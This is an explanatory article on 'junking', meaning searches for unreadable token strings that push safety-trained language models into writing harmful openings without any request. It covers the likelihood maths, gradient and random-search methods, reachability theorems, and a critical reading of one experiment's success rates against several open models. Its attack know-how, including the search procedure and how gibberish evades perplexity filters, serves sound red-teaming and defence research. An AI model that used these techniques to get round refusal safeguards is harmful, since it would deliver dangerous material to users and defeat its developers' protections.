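# Meaningless Inputs That Control Aligned Language Models: Junking, Refusals and Likelihood

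## What it means for a meaningless input to control a language model

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and their developers train them to refuse requests for harmful material. A model asked in plain words how to build a weapon will usually refuse. But researchers can find unreadable strings of characters that ask for nothing, yet make the same model start writing what it would otherwise refuse to write. Rando and Vaiter (2026) called the search for such strings "junking" in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*. Their own search produced a harmful response for 52 to 90 per cent of their targets, depending on the model.

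This is puzzling because the usual accounts of how people get past a model's refusals start with a harmful request. The user disguises the request, for example with a story or a false pretext, and the model fails to treat it as harmful. A meaningless string contains no request to disguise. Here, an input controls a model if it makes the model likely to output a text that somebody chose in advance. Control in this sense is a matter of the probabilities the model assigns to text, which are most of what it computes.

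### Tokens, templates and refusals

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "so long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with the rest spread over other words. To write text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. If it picked "all", the probability of "the" might now be 0.77. Some systems pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, while others always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In both cases, each token of the response becomes part of the input for the next one, so a few unusual tokens at the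 start can change everything after them.

The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, by repeatedly predicting the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text plausibly and has no particular disposition to refuse. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, points out that a base model given the title of a manual for making a biological weapon is likely to continue with the text of the manual.

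Developers then train the base model further. They use pairs of instructions and good responses to teach it to answer a question instead of continuing it. They also use people's comparisons of rival responses to teach it, among other things, to decline harmful requests. Safety training is the part that teaches refusal, and an aligned model is one that has had it. Like pretraining, safety training changes the model's next-token probabilities. It makes the tokens that begin a refusal very likely after a harmful request, and Millière notes that certain queries can be answered with nearly the same wording every time. A refusal by the model itself is only a likely continuation of the input, though companies may also put separate filters around the model.

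Software places a user's words in a chat template before an aligned model processes them. The template is a fixed frame with one marker that opens the developer's standing instructions, another that opens the user's turn and usually a third that opens the assistant's reply. Jurafsky and Martin show that even a question about the capital of France is formatted this way. In junking, Rando and Vaiter leave the template unchanged and put their strings in the user's slot, so the model still computes its output as an assistant's reply to a user's message, the same setting in which safety training taught it to refuse.

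### Two likelihoods

Write *x* for the input, a sequence of *n* tokens, and *y* for the target text, the *m* tokens that somebody wants the model to produce. The output likelihood is the probability of the target text given the input:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one target token, given the whole input and the target tokens before it. The input likelihood is the probability of the input itself, as a piece of text:

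$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The same network can calculate both numbers in the same way, over the target's tokens for the first and over the input's tokens for the second.

Products of many small probabilities are awkward to work with, so researchers take logarithms. The negative logarithm of the output likelihood is the loss, which is zero when the target text is certain and grows as the target becomes less likely. For the input, the usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

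$$\mathrm{ppl}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Text with a higher perplexity is less likely. A perplexity of 20 means roughly that the text was as hard to predict as a series of draws from 20 equally likely tokens.

Now suppose the target text is a harmless one, four tokens from a weather report. The table gives invented probabilities for these tokens after two different inputs.

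| Input | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Joint probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0036 | 5.63 |
| Gibberish | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

With random sampling, the ordinary input would produce the target about once in 280 attempts, and the gibberish would produce it about five times in six. With greedy decoding, the gibberish would produce it every time, because each target token has a probability above one half. Most of the ordinary input's loss, 4.61 out of 5.63, comes from the first token. Once that token is in place, the other three follow with a joint probability of 0.36, even without the gibberish.

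Gibberish can control a model without being likely text. If its tokens have an average log-probability of −11, its perplexity is e<sup>11</sup>, or about 60,000. Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta that recurs throughout these experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so choosing tokens uniformly at random would give each one a probability of 1 in 32,000. For a model with that vocabulary, a perplexity of 60,000 means that the gibberish is harder to predict than if every token had been equally likely. A model has to return probabilities for any sequence that someone can type, including sequences that never occurred in its training data, and the probability of an output given an input doesn't indicate how common that input is.

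Experiments on real models confirm the example. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) chose a sequence of random numbers and searched for an input that would make Llama 2 7B Chat, an aligned model, output it. The probability of that output was 0 per cent without the attack and 100 per cent after an unreadable input of 256 tokens, from which no person could have predicted the numbers.

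Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, measured both likelihoods. They searched for 20-token gibberish inputs that would make models produce ordinary sentences, including the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the average loss per token of these sentences was 0.60 after the gibberish and 1.9 after a plain instruction to repeat the sentence, which the instruction supplied. Those losses correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.15, so gibberish was more effective than a direct request at getting this model to produce a given sentence. The comparison somewhat favored gibberish, because the search had a thousand steps to fit each input to its sentence, while the instruction was a single untuned wording. A chat model may also begin with a courtesy before repeating the sentence, which would raise the loss after the instruction. In Vicuna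 7B, which was trained extensively on conversations that users had shared, the order was reversed, with losses of 0.26 after gibberish and 0.09 after the instruction.

The gibberish was no more likely as text than random tokens. Cherepanova and Zou report average perplexities of 11.73 for the gibberish, 11.56 for random strings and 4.10 for natural prompts. These figures are almost certainly logarithms of perplexity, since random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 could hardly have a perplexity below 12. The actual perplexities would then be about 124,000, 105,000 and 60.

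### What the searches look for

Searches of this kind work on the output likelihood alone. They look for the input that makes the loss on the target text as small as possible:

$$\min_{x}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(y_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

A search starts from an arbitrary string, changes a token and recomputes the loss. It keeps the change if the target text has become more likely and reverts it otherwise, and it repeats this many thousands of times.

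The formula does not reward readable text, and very few strings are readable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>90</sup> possible twenty-token inputs, nearly all of them nonsense. Unsurprisingly, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) observe in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that unconstrained searches typically end in gibberish. The unreadability is a by-product of the search and does not help the attacker.

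The choice of target text matters as much as the search. An attacker who fixes the entire output in advance learns nothing from it, because they must already know the text. Attacks on aligned models therefore target only an opening, usually an affirmative phrase that restates the harmful task, and the model supplies the rest. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found that a few such tokens tend to switch a model into a kind of "mode" in which it goes straight on to the objectionable content. They explain that the opening should restate the task because a search that targeted only an agreeable first word could succeed by changing the subject, so that the model agreed to something innocent.

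In junking, the opening matters even more because it is the only place where the harmful subject appears in words. Once the model has produced the opening, the subject is part of the context for every later token. Rando and Vaiter warn that a model may still reproduce the target text perfectly and then decline to continue, so a low loss alone does not establish a harmful response.

### Junk sequences, gibberish suffixes and readable jailbreaks

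A junk sequence is the string that a successful junking search produces. It makes up the user's entire message, is unreadable to people and contains no request. Most earlier research on automated attacks deals with gibberish suffixes, which are unreadable strings that an attacker adds to a harmful request written in ordinary words. A person reading such a message can still tell what the attacker is requesting. Readable jailbreaks are written entirely in ordinary language and typically place the request inside fiction or a role-play.

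Readable jailbreaks, gibberish suffixes and junk sequences need different explanations. Millière can explain readable jailbreaks as exploiting a conflict between two things the model learned in training, to be helpful and to avoid harm. A gibberish suffix offers no pretext, but the request beside it supplies the topic, so the suffix only has to tip the model from refusing to complying. A junk sequence has to supply the topic as well as make the model comply. According to Rando and Vaiter, with no request as an anchor, the search must recover whatever context the model needs before the target text becomes natural to write. Accounts of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion or disguise do not explain this case, which is much of why it is theoretically interesting.

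Junk sequences and readable jailbreaks also differ as text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on attacks that hide instructions in the material a model processes, tested a rule that rejects inputs of high perplexity. The rule worked extremely well against a search that produces unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produces readable prose. How well a defence works against one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence of how well it works against the other.

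### Where the methods came from

Researchers were searching for such inputs before language models were trained to refuse requests. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they accompany. They chose replacement tokens using the gradient, a calculation from inside the model that estimates how the loss would change if one token replaced another. Three added words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent, and another trigger made GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI, write racist text. The GPT-2 search did about as well when they left out the users' text, which comes close to junking, except that GPT-2 had no safety training to overcome. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*,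 used a variant of the search to find prompts that bring out what a model learned in pretraining. Their prompts could read as nonsense, yet the best of them took RoBERTa to 91 per cent accuracy on film reviews, against 85 for a prompt they wrote by hand. Zou and colleagues extended AutoPrompt in 2023 to attack aligned models. Their algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, considers replacements at every position of the suffix at each step, whereas AutoPrompt fixes on one position beforehand. This seemingly small change raised the rate of exact matches with a harmful target string from 25 to 88 per cent, and some of the resulting suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals they could not access. Geiping and colleagues used the same algorithm in 2024 to control models with no request in the input, and Rando and Vaiter credit them with that observation. In 2026, Rando and Vaiter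 added the word "junking" and a deliberately crude search that uses no gradient and tries random tokens one position at a time. They offer it as a diagnostic and not as a realistic threat, since it needs the model's probabilities and its results are easy to spot as unlikely text. They reason that if even so simple a method finds junk sequences in an aligned model, the sequences cannot be very hard to reach.

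## What mathematics says about which outputs an input can force

Rando and Vaiter's searches often succeeded, but each success concerns one model and one target. A theorem could be more general, showing for instance that every model of a certain kind has an input that produces each output, or that no input produces some outputs. Several groups have proved such results since 2023. Their assumptions differ widely, and few of the theorems apply directly to a string of tokens typed into a chatbot.

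### Counting inputs and outputs

The simplest argument is to count strings. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 14.97 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 32,000), so an input of 100 tokens, the length Rando and Vaiter used, carries about 1,497 bits, and a target of 20 tokens about 299. There are roughly 10<sup>450</sup> such inputs and 10<sup>90</sup> such targets. Under greedy decoding, each input produces exactly one 20-token opening, so if the inputs were spread evenly across the openings, about 10<sup>360</sup> inputs would produce each one.

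Inputs need not be spread evenly across outputs. A model that ignored its input and always wrote the same sentence would have just as many possible inputs but only one output. Counting shows that there are enough inputs for control to be possible, but the model's weights determine how much control they give in practice.

Counting proves that short inputs cannot force most long outputs. Without random sampling, each input produces one output, so inputs of 20 tokens can produce at most one in 10<sup>360</sup> of the possible 100-token outputs. Random sampling hardly changes this. The probabilities of all outputs of a given length add up to at most one, so a single input can give a probability of 1 per cent or more to at most 100 of them. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument precise for transformers, the type of network behind most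 current language models. If prompts grow more slowly than answers, then beyond a certain length some answer has no prompt that makes it likely, and that length does not depend on the transformer's weights.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, proved a similar limit for a more powerful attacker, who can feed the model arbitrary vectors in place of tokens. (A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, before doing anything else with it.) Computers store numbers with finite precision, so even this attacker has a finite number of distinguishable inputs. For *m* vectors of *d* numbers each, the number of outputs the model can produce is at most

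$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

where *r* is the largest size a vector can have and *ε* is the smallest difference that affects the model. The number of possible outputs of *n* tokens grows as the vocabulary size to the power *n*. The longest outputs that such an attacker can generally force therefore grow at most in proportion to *m*, and beyond that length the share within reach falls exponentially.

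Meyer and colleagues tested this by optimising between one and five input vectors to make a model reproduce a given text exactly. The success rate stayed high for texts up to a critical length and then dropped sharply. The critical length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors, but their basic formula overestimated this growth rate by a factor of about 8 to 20, depending on the model. They used vectors because searching directly over tokens was intractable, but their upper limits also hold for tokens, since every token is one of the vectors the attacker could have chosen.

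Raw bit counts also overstate control because a model does not turn each bit of input into a bit of output. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) found that an attacker who could directly set the numbers inside Pythia models needed 15 to 25 bits of input for each bit of output. At that rate, a 20-token target would require an input of 300 to 500 tokens. The rate probably doesn't carry over to tokens, because the last few bits of an internal number may have little effect, whereas changing any bit of a token's index gives a different token.

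An arbitrary 20-token string carries 299 bits of information, but readable text carries much less. At a perplexity of 20, a token carries about 4.3 bits and a 20-token opening about 86. An aligned model gives a harmful opening a lower probability than that, which makes the opening harder to force, but the model's training on English still helps the attacker. Meyer and colleagues saw the same difference in their experiments, where they could reproduce longer passages from books than random strings.

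### Recovering a behaviour that training made rare

Counting takes no account of what training did to the model. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether a prompt can bring back a behaviour that training has made rare. They assign every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and treat the model as a probability distribution over text. They then split the distribution into two components:

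$$P(s)=\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s)$$

Here *s* is any text, *P*<sub>−</sub> is an ill-behaved component, *P*<sub>+</sub> is a well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. The components might correspond to different sources in the training data, such as abusive forum posts and courteous letters. In this picture, safety training makes *α* small.

A prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved component after a text *s* are

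$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A text that is more probable under *P*<sub>−</sub> than under *P*<sub>+</sub> therefore moves the model towards *P*<sub>−</sub>, and more such text multiplies the effect. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence drawn from *P*<sub>−</sub> contributes more than *β* nats of evidence on average. One nat, the natural-logarithm unit of evidence, multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

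Suppose that the prior odds are one in a million and each unit of prompt supplies 0.5 nats. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so about 28 units bring the odds to even. If training made the behaviour a thousand times rarer still, 14 more units would make up the difference. The theorem itself asks for considerably more than even odds. It states that a prompt of length

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

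exists that brings the model's average score to within *ε* of the ill-behaved component's worst guaranteed level. With *ε* at 0.1, the odds have to reach about 40 to one in favour of the ill-behaved component, and the example needs 35 units. The length depends only on the logarithm of *α*, so reducing *α* is a weak defence unless training reduces it to zero.

The same arithmetic applies to two common precautions. If a developer generates 1,000 responses and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the guaranteed prompt length grows by the logarithm of 1,000 divided by *β*, again 14 units in the example. If the developer puts standing instructions to behave well before the user's message, the guaranteed length grows roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions.

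Wolf and colleagues measure prompts in sentences, and their experiments suggest that a sentence supplies far more than 0.5 nats. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so the researchers used Llama 2 13B Chat as the well-behaved one and a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable as the ill-behaved one. They estimate *β* at 5 to 20 nats per sentence and log(1/*α*) at 18 to 30, so a prompt would need between one and six sentences to reach even odds. The original chat model became disagreeable after about three sentences sampled from the disagreeable copy. Their estimate of *β* for the base model was only a fifth as large. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier for a prompt to single out.

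The theorem relies on two strong assumptions about real models: *P*<sub>−</sub> stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt, and *α* is a fixed number above zero for texts of every length. Assuming that a distribution splits into two components is not restrictive, since any distribution can be split in countless ways. By the first equation, the model's probability for any text is at least *α* times the probability under *P*<sub>−</sub>, however long the text is. Suppose a model tends to recover, and after each bad sentence is only half as likely as *P*<sub>−</sub> to write another. After 20 sentences, its probability for the whole text is about a millionth of the probability under *P*<sub>−</sub>. The ratio keeps halving with each further bad sentence, so it eventually falls below any fixed *α*, and the theorem does not cover such a model. The experiments are consistent with the assumptions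 over a handful of sentences, for one family of models and two behaviours, with a fine-tuned copy in place of the true component.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the prompts will be gibberish. The prompts in the proof are samples from *P*<sub>−</sub>, so they may be readable examples of the bad behaviour. The proof then amounts to the familiar point that a model continues in the manner of the text it has been given. The theorem guarantees a kind of behaviour in the next sentence, whereas junking is meant to produce a particular opening.

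Still, the equation for the odds allows gibberish to control the output, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, and both can be tiny. A 100-token string with a log-probability of −1,100 under *P*<sub>−</sub> and −1,114 under *P*<sub>+</sub> provides 14 nats of evidence for *P*<sub>−</sub>, enough to overcome odds of a million to one, although the string is wildly improbable as text under both components. Experiments are needed to show whether junk sequences really work by shifting a balance of this kind.

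### Which outputs are within reach of a short input

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems such as aircraft, to language models. It divides the model's input into an imposed text, which the user cannot change, and a control input of at most *k* tokens, which the user chooses freely and places before the imposed text. The reachable set contains every output that some control input makes the model produce under greedy decoding. In junking, the imposed text is only the chat template.

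They proved a limit for a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer in which information passes between tokens. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, so it is the sum of a contribution from the imposed text and a contribution from the control input. To reach a desired output exactly, the control input has to cancel whatever part of the imposed contribution points in a different direction. Write *y*<sub>⊥</sub> for the part of the layer's output, given the imposed text alone, that is perpendicular to the desired output. The desired output is out of reach if, at any position,

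$$\lVert y_\perp\rVert > k\,\gamma$$

where *γ* depends on the layer's weights, the imposed text and the maximum size of the control vectors. If the perpendicular part has length 3 and *γ* is 0.5, no control input of five tokens or fewer can succeed. From six tokens on, the theorem says nothing either way. It can only rule outputs out, it rules out fewer as the input gets longer, and it describes one layer, where a full model has dozens with other operations between them.

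Bhargava and colleagues ran their measurements on whole models, namely the base models Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took short passages from Wikipedia and searched for control inputs of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. They found such an input over 97 per cent of the time when the target was the token that really came next in the passage, and at least 85 per cent of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens to which the model already gave the highest probability. These targets were often probable to begin with, so both results are less dramatic than they may sound.

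A more revealing test drew its targets evenly from the whole range, from the most likely token to the least likely. Inputs of up to ten tokens made Falcon-7b produce 46 per cent of them. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after four control tokens or fewer, and among the targets the search reached, the length of input required was almost unrelated to the token's original rank. An output's low probability in an ordinary context is therefore poor evidence that a short input cannot force it. This matters for safety training, which works by lowering the probability of certain outputs.

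The remaining 54 per cent of searches failed, even though ten tokens from Falcon's 65,536-token vocabulary carry 160 bits and a one-token target carries only 16. Having more possible inputs than targets does not guarantee that every target can be reached. But a failed search does not show that no input exists, so these figures are lower bounds on what is reachable. They also cover only single tokens. Forcing a sequence is harder because the input has to remain effective as each new token joins the context.

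Later work in the same tradition has produced more pessimistic results about control. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) estimated reachable sets by sampling inputs and recording a property of the responses, such as formality. They found that models were seldom fully controllable, even on simple tasks. *Controllable AI* (2026) reports that Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, still could not reach most of the formality scale after five turns of corrections.

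These results are compatible with the success of junking, because "unreachable" has a weaker meaning here. Suppose the scale has 20 divisions. By Cheng and colleagues' formula, about 600 sampled inputs are enough to find, with 95 per cent confidence, every division that at least one input in a hundred reaches. An output that only one input in 10<sup>50</sup> produces would count as unreachable, but a search guided by the output's likelihood is meant to find such rare inputs.

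### If the input could be any vector

The broadest theorem comes from *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025). A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab call a type of neural network component "almost always surjective" if, for nearly all settings of its weights, nearly every output has such an input. The exceptional weight settings and the exceptional outputs each form a set with zero volume, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has zero area, and a point chosen at random will almost surely miss such a set. They argue that because training involves so much randomness, a trained model will almost surely avoid the exceptional weight settings, whatever data or method the developers used.

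Their main result concerns pre-layer normalisation, which is standard in modern transformers. A component with this design computes

$$g(x)=x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

where *x* is the input vector, LN rescales it to a standard size, and *f* is the component's main calculation, such as attention. The input also travels around *f* by a direct path and joins the result at the end. Because LN always passes on vectors of limited size, the output of *f* is limited too, however large *x* becomes.

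A one-dimensional version shows why this makes *g* surjective. Suppose the added term always lies between −3 and 3 and the desired output is 10. An input of 7 gives at most 10, and an input of 13 gives at least 10. The function is continuous, so some input between 7 and 13 gives exactly 10. In higher dimensions, Jiang and Haghtalab rewrite the requirement *g*(*x*) = *y* as *x* = *y* − *f*(LN(*x*)). The right-hand side is bounded, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map of a ball into itself leaves some point unmoved, and that point is the required input.

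The proof requires only that *f* is continuous, so it holds whatever the model learned. A composition of surjective functions is surjective, so the result extends to a whole stack of transformer layers. Several components are not surjective on their own.

| Component | Almost always surjective? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Any continuous component with pre-layer normalisation | Yes | The direct path has no limit, while the added term does |
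| Retention, a simplified form of attention | Yes | Its output grows without limit as the input grows, for almost all weights |
| Ordinary (softmax) attention | No | For some weights, a small first output keeps the second output small |
| Two-layer feed-forward network with ReLU or GeLU units | No | For some weights, one output coordinate has a minimum value |

A "no" means that the exceptions occupy a real share of the possible weight settings. Individual attention layers may still be surjective.

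Jiang and Haghtalab tried the idea on GPT-2. They looked for input vectors that would make its final layer produce 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of random words. They succeeded with all 45. But they optimised a separate input vector for every output token and read off the token at each position, so GPT-2 was not continuing from its own output, which is how it normally generates text.

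A user can supply only tokens, not arbitrary vectors, and in Llama 2 7B the embeddings of the 32,000 tokens are isolated points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The vector that Brouwer's theorem provides may be far from all of these points and much larger than any of them. The set of all token strings is countable, meaning that its members can be listed one after another, while the possible output vectors form a continuum. Token inputs therefore miss almost all output vectors. This does not determine which texts they can produce, because each output token corresponds to a region of vectors, and any point in that region produces the token.

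Jiang and Haghtalab also prove that surjectivity fails as soon as a transformer takes its first output vector as its next input. The direct path carries that vector through to the second output, so the two outputs can differ by no more than a fixed amount, and an attacker cannot choose both freely. But this negative result is also about vectors. A real model converts its output into a token and feeds back that token's embedding, and two nearby vectors may well correspond to quite different tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems do not directly apply to prompt-based attacks on language models. The positive theorem does show that safety training cannot remove an output from a model altogether if an attacker can set the input vectors.

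### Existence, length and search

A claim that an input can force some output may mean that such an input exists, that a short one exists, or that someone can find one. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

No theorem in this section establishes that a given chat model has a token input that makes it produce a given harmful opening. Wolf and colleagues' theorem assumes a mixture that nobody has shown real models to have, and Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem relies on inputs that users cannot type. The direct evidence is experimental. Geiping and colleagues found an input that made Llama 2 output a random sequence of numbers, which proves that such an input exists for that model and that sequence.

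An existence proof may allow inputs of any length, but the length Wolf and colleagues give is modest. Yu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed transformer, a prompt hardly changes the average loss per token of an answer that is long enough relative to the prompt. This would seriously limit an attacker who wanted to dictate a whole document, but it limits junking much less, because junking dictates only the opening and leaves the rest to the model.

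Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer under greedy decoding. Proposed solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They prove this by constructing transformers in which finding the prompt amounts to solving a logic puzzle. So no polynomial-time method works for every transformer and every target, unless one exists for all NP-complete problems.

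This worst-case hardness offers little protection in practice. Yu and colleagues constructed the hard cases deliberately, and training may never produce anything like them. Jiang and Haghtalab add that an attacker needs to succeed only on some harmful targets, so hardness in the worst case doesn't guarantee safety. Rando and Vaiter's crude random search, which isn't guaranteed to succeed, better indicates how hard the problem is for the models people use.

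## The junking experiment: searching for harmful output with no request

Geiping and colleagues used gradients to find their gibberish inputs, and a search that powerful can find very rare ones. Rando and Vaiter wanted to know how hard such inputs are to find when the output is harmful. Success with their crude search would show that junk sequences are easy to find, but failure would have shown little, because the search might have missed even common ones.

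### The search

The search begins with 100 exclamation marks in the user's slot of the chat template. At each step it moves to the next position, tries five tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, and computes the loss on the target text for each resulting input. If the best of the five has a lower loss than the current input, it replaces it. The search allows up to 100,000 evaluations per target, or 20,000 steps. Over a full search, it tries 1,000 random tokens at each position, about 3 per cent of Llama 2's vocabulary. It never changes two tokens at once, and never accepts a worse input in order to reach a better one later.

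Rando and Vaiter ran the junking experiment on Llama 2 Chat, Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, all open models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Gemma, Qwen and Mistral each come in base and instruction-tuned versions with nearly the same name. Rando and Vaiter describe all four models as aligned and use their chat templates, so they presumably tested the tuned versions. This matters because base models have little tendency to refuse. They generated all responses with greedy decoding.

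The targets were 50 openings from AdvBench, a collection of harmful tasks that Zou and colleagues published with their 2023 attack. Each opening is the start of a response that complies with a task and restates it, for example by introducing a plan to steal from a charity. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, judged each response on two scales from 1 to 10. The success score measured how harmful the response was, and the coherence score measured how closely it related to the target text. The judge used the target text because the input contained no request. A response counted as a success only if it scored 10 on both scales.

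### Success rates and costs

The search succeeded on 134 of the 200 combinations of model and target. The last column of the table is a recalculation that counts each failed target as using the maximum of 100,000 evaluations.

| Model | Successes out of 50 | Success rate | Mean evaluations, successes only | Standard deviation | Mean evaluations, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 26 | 0.52 | 49,182 | 34,573 | 73,575 |
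| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 31 | 0.62 | 33,536 | 33,548 | 58,792 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32 | 0.64 | 38,229 | 32,729 | 60,467 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 | 0.90 | 18,272 | 28,374 | 26,445 |

The published means cover only successful attacks, so they understate how many evaluations junking takes for anyone who doesn't know beforehand which targets will work. The standard deviations are also very large. One printed success on Mistral took 4,545 evaluations and one on Qwen took 99,770. A somewhat lower limit on evaluations would have turned the Qwen success into a failure, and a higher one might have raised every success rate in the table.

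Fifty targets are too few to rank most of these models by success rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 39 to 65 per cent for Gemma, 48 to 74 per cent for Llama 2, and 79 to 96 per cent for Mistral, so only Mistral's rate is clearly different from the others. Rando and Vaiter consider Gemma the most robust of the four. They may well be right, since each success on Gemma also took more searching and its openings strayed further from the target text. But the search succeeded on only five fewer targets for Gemma than for Llama 2.

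A high rate also doesn't necessarily mean that junking overcame strong safety training, because the study doesn't report how often each model complies with the same 50 tasks when asked directly. If Mistral refuses less often than the others to begin with, its 90 per cent rate partly reflects that difference.

The searches were better at forcing an opening than at producing a harmful response. On every model, the average loss fell close to zero within about 10,000 steps, and the median edit distance between the target text and the model's opening was near zero. Edit distance is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. Yet on three of the four models, more than a third of the targets never yielded a response with full marks. A model may write the opening and then refuse, or continue with something harmless.

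Some responses succeeded while the loss was still high. In one Llama 2 example, the loss had fallen by only 22 per cent from its starting value, but the opening of the model's response was within two characters of the target. The loss measures the probability of the exact target tokens, so writing "non-profit" instead of "nonprofit" can increase it substantially. The loss is useful for guiding a search, but it is a poor measure of how harmful a response will be.

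Rando and Vaiter conclude that the search is easier when the prompt has meaning. They cite earlier work in which a similar random search reached 100 per cent on the same targets and models with substantially fewer evaluations. That search adjusted a suffix to a harmful request set inside a carefully written template. Such suffixes are typically about 20 tokens long, a fifth of the length used for junking.

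The conclusion is plausible, but the earlier attack had a request, a persuasive template and a different judge. The comparison shows that the request and template together save a great deal of searching, but not how much each contributes. A search with a request but no template, scored by the same judge, would separate their effects.

### How the harmful subject enters

A junk sequence contains no request, but the search that produces it uses a target text that names the harmful task. At every evaluation, the model processes the candidate input followed by the target text, and the search keeps a change only if it makes the target text more likely. Tens of thousands of these comparisons shape the input to fit a particular subject.

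The search converts a readable sentence into an unreadable input with much the same effect. Someone first has to choose the harmful task, write an opening for it and run the search, so the experiment does not show that models produce harmful material when people type nonsense.

The examples that Rando and Vaiter print suggest that this conversion sometimes carries over ordinary words. The search draws from the full vocabulary, so it can keep tokens related to the target. Several of the Llama 2 sequences contain "Sure", the first word of every target printed with them. One Qwen response contains a promise of seven steps with emojis for emphasis. Neither detail is in the target text, but the junk sequence contains both "seven" and "emojis". Those two tokens seem to have worked as instructions, although the sequence would look meaningless to a person.

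In another case, Mistral produced an opening 64 characters away from its target and still received the highest score. The output began with an offer to help, as if replying to a request, and went on to the intended harmful task. The sequence had apparently conveyed both the subject and the expectation of help, as a request would, although it did not force the target text.

Some responses include disclaimers, such as that the content is for educational purposes only. The paper suggests a related explanation for these, which is that the search finds tokens that "replicate" the role of a prompt template, because without them the model would begin with an apology. But models often attach disclaimers to sensitive material for other reasons, and the study doesn't compare how often disclaimers appear with and without junk sequences. The paper prints only a handful of examples, presumably chosen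 for interest, so they can't establish how common any of these patterns is.

### What counted as a success

For each target, the judge scored responses from throughout the search, and the highest-scoring one became the result. An input from step 2,000 could count as a success even if the final input, with a much lower loss, produced a refusal. This is a reasonable way to test whether the search ever found a harmful response, but it also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

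Suppose that the judge wrongly gave full marks to one harmless response in 10,000, and that its errors were independent. Over 20,000 responses, the chance of at least one false success would be

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{20{,}000}\approx 0.86$$

Real responses are far from independent, because most steps leave the input unchanged and greedy decoding then repeats the same response. Neighbouring inputs also tend to produce similar text. If a search contained the equivalent of 500 independent responses, the same judge would report a false success in only 5 per cent of such searches.

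The failures also limit how much false successes could have inflated the count. If every Gemma target had carried an 86 per cent chance of a false success, about 43 of the 50 would have counted as successes even with no harmful responses, but only 26 did. This rules out the extreme case for Gemma. The count could still be inflated by a smaller amount, which nobody can estimate without checking responses by hand, and Rando and Vaiter report no such check.

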